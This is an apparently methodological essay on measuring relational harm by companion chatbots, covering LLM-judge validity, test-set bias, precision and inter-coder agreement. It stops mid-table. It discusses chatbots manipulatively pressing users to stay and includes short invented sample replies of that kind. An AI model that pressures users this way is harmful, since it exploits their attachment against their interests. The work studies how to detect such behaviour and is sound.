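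The two hypotheses can make different predictions even if we ignore outcomes and ask only whether the chatbot presses the user to stay. The examples below are invented.

| | Typical pressuring words | No such words |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply presses the user to stay** | "Already? I'll just sit here by myself until you're back." | "Sure, go. I'd just worked out what your sister meant, but it'll keep." |
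| **The reply does not press the user** | "Not yet! You asked me to keep you here until the essay was done." | "Good night, sleep well." |

The developer's sixty messages belong in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both hypotheses predict the same labels. Only messages in the other two cells can distinguish between the hypotheses. Real conversations can fall into all four cells, and the proportions are unknown until someone measures them.

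In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), an LLM judge seems to have tracked mentions of an error instead of the error itself. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent had received the wrong destination. The judge flagged any statement that contradicted the facts. When the agents could read one another's full messages, the average share of facts that an output contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the mistake had spread.

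An agent that writes "the booking record has Lisbon, the task says Barcelona" mentions a wrong destination without accepting it. Rodrigues had three other judges label each fact again, separating errors that an agent asserted from errors that it attributed to someone else. The increase in asserted errors disappeared (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.00), while mentions of errors still rose by 0.20. Better judges would not have solved the problem, since all three reproduced the original effect when Rodrigues counted mentions. The evidence comes from one experimental setup, no human has yet checked the labels, and some later runs did show a small rise in asserted errors. A set of golden examples containing only plainly true and plainly false assertions would not have exposed the fault, because every mention of an error in such a set is also an assertion of it.

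### When one author writes everything

The problem worsens when the person who writes the examples, already knowing their labels, also writes the definition and the judge's prompt. Suppose the developer defines pressure to stay as "expressing hurt or disappointment when the user leaves". This definition doesn't cover the reply about the sister, which uses curiosity instead of hurt. A developer using it will probably not write a golden example of this tactic, and the judge's prompt won't mention it. The detector can then score perfectly because the definition, the prompt and the test all omit this tactic.

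In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a test on golden examples compares very similar methods, so the result is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. It shows that the judge applies the developer's idea of pressure in much the same way as the developer does, and a mistake in that idea won't lower the score.

Using a language model to write the examples can introduce a further problem. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that LLM judges tend to favour text from models in their own family, and that a related distortion, called preference leakage, grows with the similarity between the model that generates training data and the model that judges the results. The research mostly concerns judgements of quality, so we don't know how far it applies to labels such as "manipulative". But a model that writes manipulative messages in a certain style could plausibly recognise that style more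 easily than others.

Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where something other than the skill being tested helps a test-taker score well. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test can score well without reading well. Similarly, an LLM judge may recognize a stock line from a possessive lover because such lines are common in fiction, even if it is not good at detecting relational harm.

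It helps to use different models to write and judge the texts. In their experiment with paired edits, Chen and colleagues used three families of models to write, verify and judge the texts, whereas Akpinar and colleagues used one model for all the writing and most of the judging. But different families may share stereotypes because they learn from much of the same text, so even carefully separating the roles only reduces the problem.

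### What constructed items can establish

Defenders of golden examples can compare them to unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. Failing a unit test reveals a fault, but passing doesn't prove the program correct. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) applied this idea to hate-speech detectors. It grouped short constructed sentences by the ability each one tested, such as handling negation or recognising when a speaker quotes hateful language to condemn it. A poor result in one group pointed to a specific weakness. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, not a general strength, and this still holds even though the detectors they tested are now outdated.

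This reply is correct, and it fits Cronbach and Meehl's account. They describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Attendance is not the same as attitude, so finding the expected difference could not prove that the scale measured attitude, but finding no difference would have seriously challenged it. Similarly, if the goodbye detector misses "Already? I'll just sit here by myself until you're back", it has a problem under either hypothesis. A developer can also rerun the sixty messages whenever the underlying model changes to check whether the detector has become worse.

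Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. A golden example with a doubtful label is a design flaw, so a detector's failure on it is hard to interpret. Unit tests therefore work best with cases on which almost every reader agrees, and these tend to be the easy ones.

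The developer could also make a smaller claim, defining "pressure to stay" only as a reply to a goodbye that asks the user to remain or expresses unhappiness about the departure. Anyone could then check the label by reading the reply. Cronbach and Meehl recognise such constructs, which are close to "pure description" and require little inference beyond the observations. The wording hypothesis would no longer be a rival hypothesis, because the detector would be meant to detect wording.

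This answers much of the objection, but it limits what the developer can claim. The developer still has to show that sixty invented replies represent the ways real chatbots ask users to stay. And a detector that counts every expression of unhappiness will also flag a fond "aww, I was enjoying this". That is fine if the developer only reports how often the chatbot uses such language, but a claim about pressure, and especially one about harm, needs further evidence connecting the language with what happens to users.

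Minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in one respect, are a more direct test because they can fill the two missing cells in the table. The developer could keep the reply "Not yet, stay a little longer" and change only the preceding message, so that the user says dinner is ready in one version and asks for help finishing an essay in the other. A detector that flags both versions is ignoring the context. The developer could also keep the pressure but remove the familiar words. Chen and colleagues' judges missed most of the edits that changed a claim, so this kind of test can expose weaknesses.

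Unlike success on ordinary golden examples, success on such pairs would be evidence against a simple wording hypothesis, but it would not rule out a subtler version. The writer still has to show that the user wants to stay, and may do so in a standard way, such as an explicit request, that the detector learns to recognise. Real users may give no sign of what they want. The writer also still decides which version contains pressure. Independent readers can check that decision, but they cannot observe the effect on the user, because the user is fictional.

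### Human labels as the standard

Replacing the writer's labels with those of independent people is an improvement, because it removes the guarantee that every message matches its label. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the human judgements may also be invalid. Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. This is convergent evidence, and its strength depends on how well the human scores measure the construct.

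Chehbouni and colleagues use the example of SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies used these ratings to test LLM judges but changed the task. One used a scale from 1 to 3, another used a scale up to 100, and some had the judge choose between two summaries. The definition of fluency also changed, and one study left it out. A correlation with the original ratings would therefore not show which quality the people and the judge had both measured. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such correlations can look artificially high when the human annotators are very uncertain.

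*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that does not examine relational harm, but its argument applies to any detector whose developer treats human labels as the truth. If coders receive a definition of pressure that covers only hurt and disappointment, they may all miss the reply about the sister. They will then agree with one another and with the detector. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) takes a similar view of combining several human judges, LLM judges and other data sources. Agreement among them can increase confidence in a finding, but it does not prove that any one judge is valid.

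Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with psychiatrists' ratings. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating is just another measure of the construct, with its own faults.

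Imperfect human judgement can still be a starting point. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch and valued thermometers partly because the readings matched what they felt. People later trusted the thermometer more because its readings also fitted other observations, such as melting points and the pressure of gases. Human labels could serve the same purpose for a detector of relational harm if researchers also collect other observations that could show the labels to be wrong, such as whether users managed to leave when they wanted to.

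## How constructed test sets raise accuracy figures

Even if the developer labelled all sixty goodbye messages correctly, and "pressure to stay" means only what the developer took it to mean, the perfect score can still poorly predict how the detector will do on real replies. The sixty messages are probably easier to tell apart than real ones, and half of them contain pressure, which is probably a far larger share than in real traffic. Medical researchers have studied both problems since the 1970s and have measured how much the choice of test cases can raise a score.

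### Sick patients and healthy controls

A quick way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to try it on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, call this a two-gate design, in which cases and controls come from two separate populations. A set of golden examples has the same design, since the status of every message is known before it is included.

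In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study will overstate how well a test confirms and rules out a disease unless it includes a broad spectrum of people with and without the disease. They named two tests, one for bowel cancer and one for bacterial infection, that doctors had welcomed and later stopped trusting.

Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test. The test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either plainly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

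They also give an invented numerical example. A study tries a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In that sample, 96% of the positive results are correct. Among a family doctor's patients with similar symptoms, 10% have a bacterial infection, so the doctor adjusts for the lower prevalence and expects 78% of positive results to be correct. But in the general population the test has a sensitivity of only 72% and a specificity of 92%, so the correct figure is 50%, and adjusting for prevalence removed less than half of the error.

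*The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett and Haynes, 2002) describes a real example, a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart pumps badly. Researchers at one hospital compared healthy people with patients already known to be ill, found no overlap between their results, and called the test a useful diagnostic aid. Another group picked the cut-off that best separated severe cases from healthy people, and again the results looked excellent. A third group asked family doctors to refer patients they suspected of having heart failure. Of the 126 who came, about a third had the condition. The test was positive for 88% of them, but it was negative for only 34% of those without the condition, and the researchers concluded that routine use would be unlikely to improve diagnosis.

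Lijmer and colleagues estimated the average size of the effect in 1999 from 184 studies of diagnostic tests. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports, studies with separately chosen cases and controls overstated performance about threefold. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 4.5.) The figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))

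A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling the odds ratio to 48 corresponds to about 87% for each. A threefold increase is therefore a smaller change in accuracy than it sounds, but reporting an error rate of 13% when it is really 20% can matter a great deal when true cases are rare.

Nobody has made the same estimate for detectors of relational harm, and the medical average may not apply to them. The inflation could well be larger, because the developer wrote the goodbye messages to be recognisable, whereas even the sickest patients in hospital studies were real.

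### Thirty dialogues

In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested an LLM judge meant to interrupt a chatbot conversation when a parasocial relationship appears. A parasocial relationship is an attachment to a persona that cannot return it.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote thirty dialogues of twenty utterances each. In ten of them a parasocial relationship developed. In another ten the chatbot was sycophantic, flattering the user or agreeing too readily, but there was no parasocial relationship. The last ten had neither. (Claude was more willing to write bad behaviour for a chatbot called GPT5 than for one called Claude.)

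The judge was also a Claude model, Opus 4.1. It received each dialogue one utterance at a time, with all the earlier ones, and decided whether the user and chatbot had a parasocial relationship. Rath and colleagues asked it five times at every step, for a total of 3,000 judgements, and then compared three rules for blocking a conversation.

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked | Neutral dialogues blocked | Accuracy |
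|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80% |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |

Rath and colleagues made unanimity their main rule because a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, while a miss only delays detection until the next turn. That reason is sensible and doesn't depend on the results. But they also used the same thirty dialogues to conclude that unanimity was the best of the three rules and to report its perfect score. Sackett and Haynes warn that in medicine, a cut-off that does best on one set of patients will usually do a little or a lot worse on the next.

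Rath and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They call the work a feasibility study with preliminary evidence, list the synthetic dialogues as a limitation, and ask for trials with real users. They considered blocking or rewriting replies only in principle. They note that the method uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

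### What made the dialogues easy

The parasocial dialogues were very clear cases. Under the unanimity rule, the judge blocked these ten conversations after an average of 2.2 utterances, although Rath and colleagues write that parasocial cues often emerge gradually. Across the full dialogues, 89 of the 100 user messages and 97 of the 100 chatbot replies received all five votes.

Requiring all five calls to agree causes few misses on material like this. If each call has a 99% chance of flagging an obvious case, and the calls are independent, all five will flag it 95% of the time. For a subtler case with a 70% chance per call, all five will flag it only 17% of the time. Later turns would give the judge more chances, as Rath and colleagues say, but the ten dialogues contain hardly any subtle stretches, so we can't tell from them how many turns it would need.

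The detector blocked one conversation on its opening message alone. In it, the user says that the media lies and adds, "You're the only source I trust now." Many readers would see distrust of the press in that message before attachment to a chatbot. The flag counted as a correct early detection because the dialogue already had the label "parasocial". If the same message had opened one of the other twenty dialogues, the flag would have counted as a false alarm.

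A lookalike is a harmless item that resembles a harmful one. The sycophantic dialogues served this purpose, and including them was the best decision in the design. Without them, the majority rule, which needs three votes, would have been right on all 20 of the remaining dialogues. If the sycophantic dialogues had been the only harmless ones, it would have been right on 14 of 20. The judge and the rule are the same in both cases, so the choice of harmless examples alone moves accuracy from 100% to 70%.

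The design had no groups for other harmless lookalikes, such as ordinary affection (a user enjoys a warm chat and then goes out to meet friends) or a romance that the user plays as fiction. The thirty harmless goodbyes also lack lookalikes if they all resemble "Good night, sleep well."

A test set can also contain too many harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Most real traffic is mundane, and a detector should easily classify a request for a pasta recipe as harmless. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a diagnostic test usually has higher specificity and lower sensitivity when used in a population where the disease is rarer. A developer who filled the harmless half of the test set with borderline affection would therefore understate the detector's specificity on ordinary traffic.

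If a lexicon picks out suspicious messages and an LLM judge reviews only those, specificity measured on unfiltered messages will overstate the judge's specificity, because the harmless messages it receives already look harmful. Sackett and Haynes report a parallel from appendicitis. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen had a specificity of 89% among patients in primary care but 16% on surgical wards, because doctors had referred the patients who had the sign, including those without appendicitis.

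Single-message tests leave out harm that is recognizable only from earlier messages. Rath and colleagues did better than most because their judge received the whole dialogue so far. But their dialogues ended after twenty utterances, and a longer conversation has more chances to be wrongly blocked, since a single flag is enough to block it. Under the majority rule, the judge flagged only 14 of the 200 sycophantic utterances (7%), but those flags were enough to block six of the ten conversations.

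When unanimity was required, the detector flagged none of the 400 utterances in the harmless dialogues. If errors were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per utterance would also flag none of 400 harmless utterances about 13% of the time. That detector would wrongly block 10% of harmless conversations with twenty utterances and 92% of those with five hundred. The 92% figure is probably too high, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. Still, one user's conversation with a companion app can easily reach five hundred utterances, and a test on short dialogues provides little evidence about how often the detector would wrongly block conversations that long.

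A developer who writes both a lexicon and the messages used to test it will use many of the same phrases in each. Real chatbots use a wider range of phrases, so the lexicon will be less sensitive to their messages than to the test messages. An LLM judge doesn't use a list of phrases, but it can have the same advantage when one model both writes and judges the texts, as Claude did here. Ransohoff and Feinstein asked for the test and the diagnosis to be independent for this reason, and making five calls to one model doesn't meet that requirement.

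**Ambiguous items.** Sackett and Haynes list including indeterminate results among the keys to a valid study. Developers of golden examples often delete drafts that could be read either way before anyone can count them. Suppose a detector is right on 98% of clear messages and 60% of ambiguous ones, and a fifth of real messages are ambiguous. Its accuracy is about 90% on real messages but 98% on a test set without ambiguous items. Deleting these items is reasonable in a unit test but misleading when the developer gives 98% as the detector's accuracy.

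### Half harmful, half harmless

Even if a balanced test set measured sensitivity and specificity exactly, it would give the wrong precision, because precision depends on how common the true cases are. The table shows the results for a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% applied to 100,000 replies.

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
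| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector gives the right label 95% of the time in every row, but the rows differ in how many harmless replies it could mislabel. The lowest prevalence is plausible, since Nguyen and colleagues found claims of exclusivity in about 0.13% of user messages.

A detector with 2% precision can still be useful if a person reviews every flag. The reviewer would read 5,090 replies to find 95 true cases. Without the detector, they would have to read almost all 100,000 to find as many. But a company that automatically blocked every flagged reply would block more than fifty harmless replies for every harmful one.

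Since the developer chooses the proportion of harmful examples in a constructed set, the precision measured on it applies only to that set. A sample from real traffic would solve this, but it has to be very large when cases are rare. In a study of hearing tests for children starting school, Hyde and colleagues had to use separate groups of cases and controls because so few of the children had the condition being tested for. This design can't estimate precision directly, though it can still estimate sensitivity and specificity, at the risk of inflating them.

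### How little thirty correct answers rule out

The goodbye detector labelled all thirty harmless messages correctly, so its measured specificity is 100%. If its true specificity is *s*, the chance of thirty correct labels in a row is *s*<sup>30</sup>. A 95% confidence interval leaves out values of *s* that would make the result less than 2.5% likely, and the lower limit is therefore the value that solves

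*s*<sup>30</sup> = 0.025, which gives *s* = 88.4%.

A detector that wrongly flags more than one in nine harmless replies could therefore plausibly have passed the test. If 1% of replies were harmful and the detector caught them all, its precision would be 8%.

Rath and colleagues used twenty harmless dialogues and ten parasocial ones, so the same calculation gives lower limits of 83.2% for specificity and 69.2% for sensitivity.

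To raise the lower limit for specificity to 99%, a developer would need to test about 370 harmless examples without a single mistake. Even then, precision at 1% prevalence could be as low as 50%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the test messages are a random sample of the replies the detector will be used on. Adding more messages of the same easy kind would narrow the interval, but the specificity figure would still be too high.

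### Estimating how common the behaviour is

Researchers also use detectors to estimate how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way, and here small errors in specificity do the most damage. A detector's flag rate is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a standard formula in epidemiology:

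prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a detector flags 6% of a chatbot's replies and has a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate then depends on specificity as follows.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 94% | 0% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 96% | 2.6% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 7.5% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 96% doubles the estimate. If specificity is below 94%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so at least one of the figures must be wrong for this traffic. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 95%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.8%.

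The detector's perfect score on thirty harmless goodbyes is consistent with every row of the table. A company that used this test to correct its flag rate could honestly report either that its chatbot never presses users to stay or that it does so in one in thirteen replies.

To tell a specificity of 95% from one of 96%, a developer would want to measure it to within about half a percentage point, which takes roughly 7,300 harmless replies from the same traffic. Coders also have to label those replies, and their mistakes affect the result. Suppose the true specificity is 96%, but one in a hundred of the replies they labeled harmless actually contained pressure, which the detector rightly flagged. The measured specificity would be 95%, and the estimated prevalence would fall by half.

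## Agreement among human coders

If only one person has labelled the replies, a developer can't find the one in a hundred that is mislabelled. When a second person labels the same replies independently, each disagreement marks a reply that at least one of them mislabelled or that the definition doesn't settle. Agreement doesn't prove that either coder is right, because both can make the same mistake, as two teachers would if they graded essays by word count. But if coders often disagree, the reference labels depend on whom the developer hired, and so do the sensitivity and specificity calculated from them.

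Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 real replies from a companion chatbot. Each flags 20 replies as pressuring the user to stay, but they flag only 10 of the same replies. If the developer uses the first coder's labels as the reference, a detector that exactly copied the second coder would have 50% sensitivity and 50% precision. The developer might then spend months trying to fix detector errors that are actually disagreements between the two coders.

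### From a codebook to reference labels

Human coding starts with a codebook. With a definition such as "the chatbot makes it harder for the user to leave", a coder can't be sure how to label "I'll miss you", pressure inside a story that the user asked for, or a plea to stay when the user hasn't said goodbye. A usable codebook has a written rule for each of these cases, with an example on either side of the line. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) used rules of this kind to label the output of AI assistants that people might ask for help in manipulating someone else. Under its rules, concrete help with manipulation is harmful when given to a user who is trying to manipulate, while safety advice to a possible victim is not.

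Coders then try the codebook on a pilot batch, compare their labels and revise the rules, which may take several rounds. Zhang and colleagues' first codebook failed at this stage because manipulation and infidelity fitted none of its categories. The pilot items shouldn't count towards the final agreement figure, because the team wrote the rules partly to settle them.

In the main round, each coder labels the examples without seeing the other coders' labels or the detector's. Tan and colleagues likewise hid the automated judge's labels from their annotators. The team calculates agreement from the coders' labels before anyone discusses them. Coders who talk through their disagreements usually end up agreeing, whether because the codebook was clear or because one of them was more senior, so agreement after discussion is almost no evidence that the codebook is clear.

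An automatic correction can also affect agreement figures. In *HRGuard*, Tan and colleagues relabeled any output that an annotator had marked as an appropriate refusal as "not harmful" before calculating agreement. The rule is reasonable, since refusing to help with manipulation isn't harmful, but the resulting figure reflects both the annotators' judgments and the rule.

The last step is adjudication, in which a third person, or the coders in discussion, settles each disputed item to produce the reference label. With three coders, the team can also take the majority label, which is quick but hides the difference between a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict. The team should keep the original labels so that anyone who later tests a detector can check whether its errors fall on items the coders disagreed about.

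### What coders read, and who they are

A coder can label a single reply, an exchange (a user's message and the reply to it) or a whole relationship. Suppose pressure builds slowly over a conversation with fifty chatbot replies, and one coder flags only the twelfth reply while another flags only the fifteenth. They disagree about two replies but agree about the conversation as a whole. If the detector will block individual replies, agreement about the conversation doesn't show that its reference labels are reliable. *HRGuard* acknowledges a gap of this sort. Its software can step in at any of five turns, but the annotators labelled only the final output.

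Labelling whole relationships would best capture relational harm, which can take months to develop. But it would require the most reading for the fewest labels, and coders would have more room to disagree because they would have to weigh hundreds of messages against one another. Labelling individual replies produces many labels quickly, but a thousand replies from ten users are much weaker evidence than the same number from a thousand users, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

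Coders also need enough context to apply the definition, and they all need the same context. An explanation of how secrecy makes a person dependent can help one user to recognise manipulation and another to practise it. A coder who has read only the explanation has to guess why the user asked for it. If one coder reads the whole conversation and another reads only the last exchange, they may disagree even though both have applied the codebook correctly.

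Clinicians may notice patterns that other readers miss, such as a gradual loss of contact with friends. They are also expensive, and some may be quick to see illness in ordinary attachment. Trained students are easier to recruit in large numbers. Using them also tests the codebook, because if only experts can apply it, it leaves out part of the definition.

Users know things that outside coders can't, such as whether they wanted to leave. But each conversation has only one user, so nobody can calculate how much independent users agree about it. A user's answer is more valuable as a separate measurement to compare with the coders' labels.

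Giving every coder the same text removes a source of disagreement that is often unavoidable in clinical studies. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), nine raters, seven of them psychiatrists, diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients, with four to six weeks between the first and second interviews. Two clinicians in such a study may reach different diagnoses because the patient told them different things.

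### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The two coders in the example gave the same label to 980 of the 1,000 replies, 10 that both flagged and 970 that neither did. That is 98% raw agreement, but two people who each flagged 20 replies at random would be expected to agree on about 961. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder flagged replies at random but as often as before. If the coders flag shares *a* and *b* of the replies, then

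P<sub>e</sub> = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Here P<sub>e</sub> is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. The coders achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa in this form works for two coders who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of coders and missing labels, and it starts from disagreement:

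α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

To find D<sub>o</sub>, the observed disagreement, take every pair of labels on the same item. A reply with the labels "yes", "yes" and "no" has three pairs, and two of them disagree. If all items have the same number of labels, D<sub>o</sub> is the average share of disagreeing pairs. (If they don't, items with more labels count for more, and an item with a single label drops out.) D<sub>e</sub> is the share of pairs that would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. For *n* yes-or-no labels, of which *n*<sub>1</sub> are "yes" and *n*<sub>0</sub> are "no",

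D<sub>e</sub> = 2*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>0</sub> / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The two coders produced 40 "yes" labels and 1,960 "no" labels, so D<sub>e</sub> is 0.0392. They disagreed on 20 replies in 1,000, so D<sub>o</sub> is 0.02, and alpha is also 0.49. Alpha and kappa can differ when one coder flags much more often than the other, because alpha pools all coders' labels while kappa uses each coder's own rate.

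### The same twenty disagreements

In a second hypothetical case, the coders label 1,000 golden examples, half of them written to contain pressure. They again disagree on 20, and each coder is the only one to flag 10 of those.

| | Real replies | Balanced golden examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
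| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.96 because chance agreement falls from 96% to 50%. The coders disagree on 2% of the examples in both sets, but that 2% is about half of the possible agreement above chance in the first set and only 4% of it in the second. A kappa of 0.96 on golden examples is therefore almost no evidence of the kappa the same coders would reach on real traffic.

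The example also holds the number of disagreements fixed at 20. Real traffic includes more ambiguous replies than a golden set written to be clear, so coders would probably disagree about more than 20 of them, and kappa would fall further.

### Is the drop in kappa a fault?

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with invented sets of 100 cases. In the first pair, two raters agree on 85 cases in each set, but kappa is 0.70 when the two categories are about equally common and 0.32 when most cases fall into one.

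The second paradox concerns raters who use a category at different rates. Two pairs of raters each code 100 cases and agree on 60. In the first pair, one rater puts 60 cases in the first category and the other puts 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, one rater puts 60 cases there and the other puts 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair has the higher kappa even though its raters differ more in how often they use the category.

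Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each category. Positive agreement is

2 × replies that both flag / (first coder's flags + second coder's flags),

and negative agreement is the same calculation for the unflagged replies. On the real replies in the example, positive agreement is 50% and negative agreement is 99%. On the golden examples, both are 98%. These figures make the first paradox much less mysterious. In the set of 100 cases where kappa was 0.32, the raters' agreement on the rarer category was only 40%.

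Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa itself is at fault. Coders guess only when they are unsure, so it is wrong to treat all their labels as if they could be guesses. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. It estimates how often coders guess from how evenly they use the two categories, and assumes that a guess leads to agreement half the time. If *p* is the average share of items that the coders flag, the result is

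P<sub>e</sub> = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

When flags are rare, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is close to zero, whereas kappa's is close to one. AC1 is 0.98 for the real replies and 0.96 for the golden examples, so agreement looks slightly better on the real replies, even though only half of each coder's flags there matched the other's.

In one of Gwet's examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven, so raw agreement is 94.4%. AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. Suppose instead that the 125 items are chatbot replies, and that one coder flagged two as harmful while the other flagged five different ones. The negative coefficient seems to describe this case better than 0.94 does, because a developer who wanted reference labels for harmful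 replies would have none that both coders supported.

Gwet also shows that kappa can change while the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders each correctly label 95% of harmful replies and 95% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. They will agree 90.5% of the time, however common harmful replies are. By Gwet's equations, their kappa is 0.81 when half the replies are harmful and 0.14 when 1% are.

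This is a good reason not to read kappa as a measure of skill, but a weaker reason to replace it. At a prevalence of 1%, only 16% of each coder's flags would be correct, the same share as for the equally accurate detector in the earlier table. Labels with so many false positives are a poor reference even when the coders are skilled, and a low kappa correctly indicates this problem.

Shankar and Bangdiwala agree with the critics of kappa but prefer another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B. It is the sum of the squared counts of agreement divided by the sum of the products of the coders' totals. On the 1,000 real replies B is 0.98, so it has the same drawback as AC1 here. For a rare harm, I would trust a report more if it gave kappa or alpha together with positive agreement and the four counts, so that readers could calculate any other coefficient.

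### How high is high enough?

Landis and Koch proposed the most familiar scale for kappa in 1977. It classes agreement as slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that (*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of research on how much readers of medical images agree, found that most studies use this scale.

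Krippendorff is stricter, recommending that researchers rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. An alpha of 0.49, which counts as "moderate" on the more lenient scale, is too low to use by his standard.

No fixed cut-off accounts for prevalence. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two coders with 95% accuracy would be "almost perfect" on a balanced set and "slight" on real traffic. Switching to AC1 doesn't make the scale usable either, because AC1 and kappa are not comparable, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the scale's labels to AC1.

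A sensible cut-off for agreement also depends on the use. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model presses users to stay more often than the old one. Random coding errors make the difference harder to see, but a large sample can compensate. If the company is instead deciding whether to block a particular reply, a large sample doesn't make the label on that reply more reliable.

Studies that code human relationships give some idea of how well coders can agree. Psychologists who study couples' arguments with the Specific Affect Coding System work from video, so they can take account of tone of voice and facial expression, while coders of a chat transcript have only the words. Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, also has a coding system. When Moyers and colleagues tested its fourth version in 2016, four trained undergraduates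 coded 50 recordings of real treatment sessions. For most codes, reliability was good to excellent, which by the usual convention means an intraclass correlation of at least 0.60.

Agreement on relational codes for chatbots varies across studies. The median alpha for the Taxonomy of Relational Risks is 0.76, but coders agreed much less on the central label in a study of AI agents that help people manipulate one another.

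### Sixty outputs and three annotators

In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026), users ask an AI agent for help with a relationship. Some want to manipulate another person, for example by creating a stronger sense of exclusivity, and others want to protect themselves from manipulation. The possible victim is in a relationship with another human, so the results apply to companion chatbots only by analogy. But the coding problem is similar, because the annotators had to decide whether plausible advice would advance a manipulative strategy.

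Three annotators independently labelled 60 of the agent's outputs, 30 for each of the two kinds of user. They marked each output yes or no for harmful compliance (it meaningfully assists a manipulative or exploitative strategy), protective intervention (it offers constructive or protective guidance) and refusal (it explicitly declines to help). The last column of the table is calculated from the published agreement and alpha.

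| Label | Average agreement between pairs | Range across pairs | Alpha | Share of labels in the rarer category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
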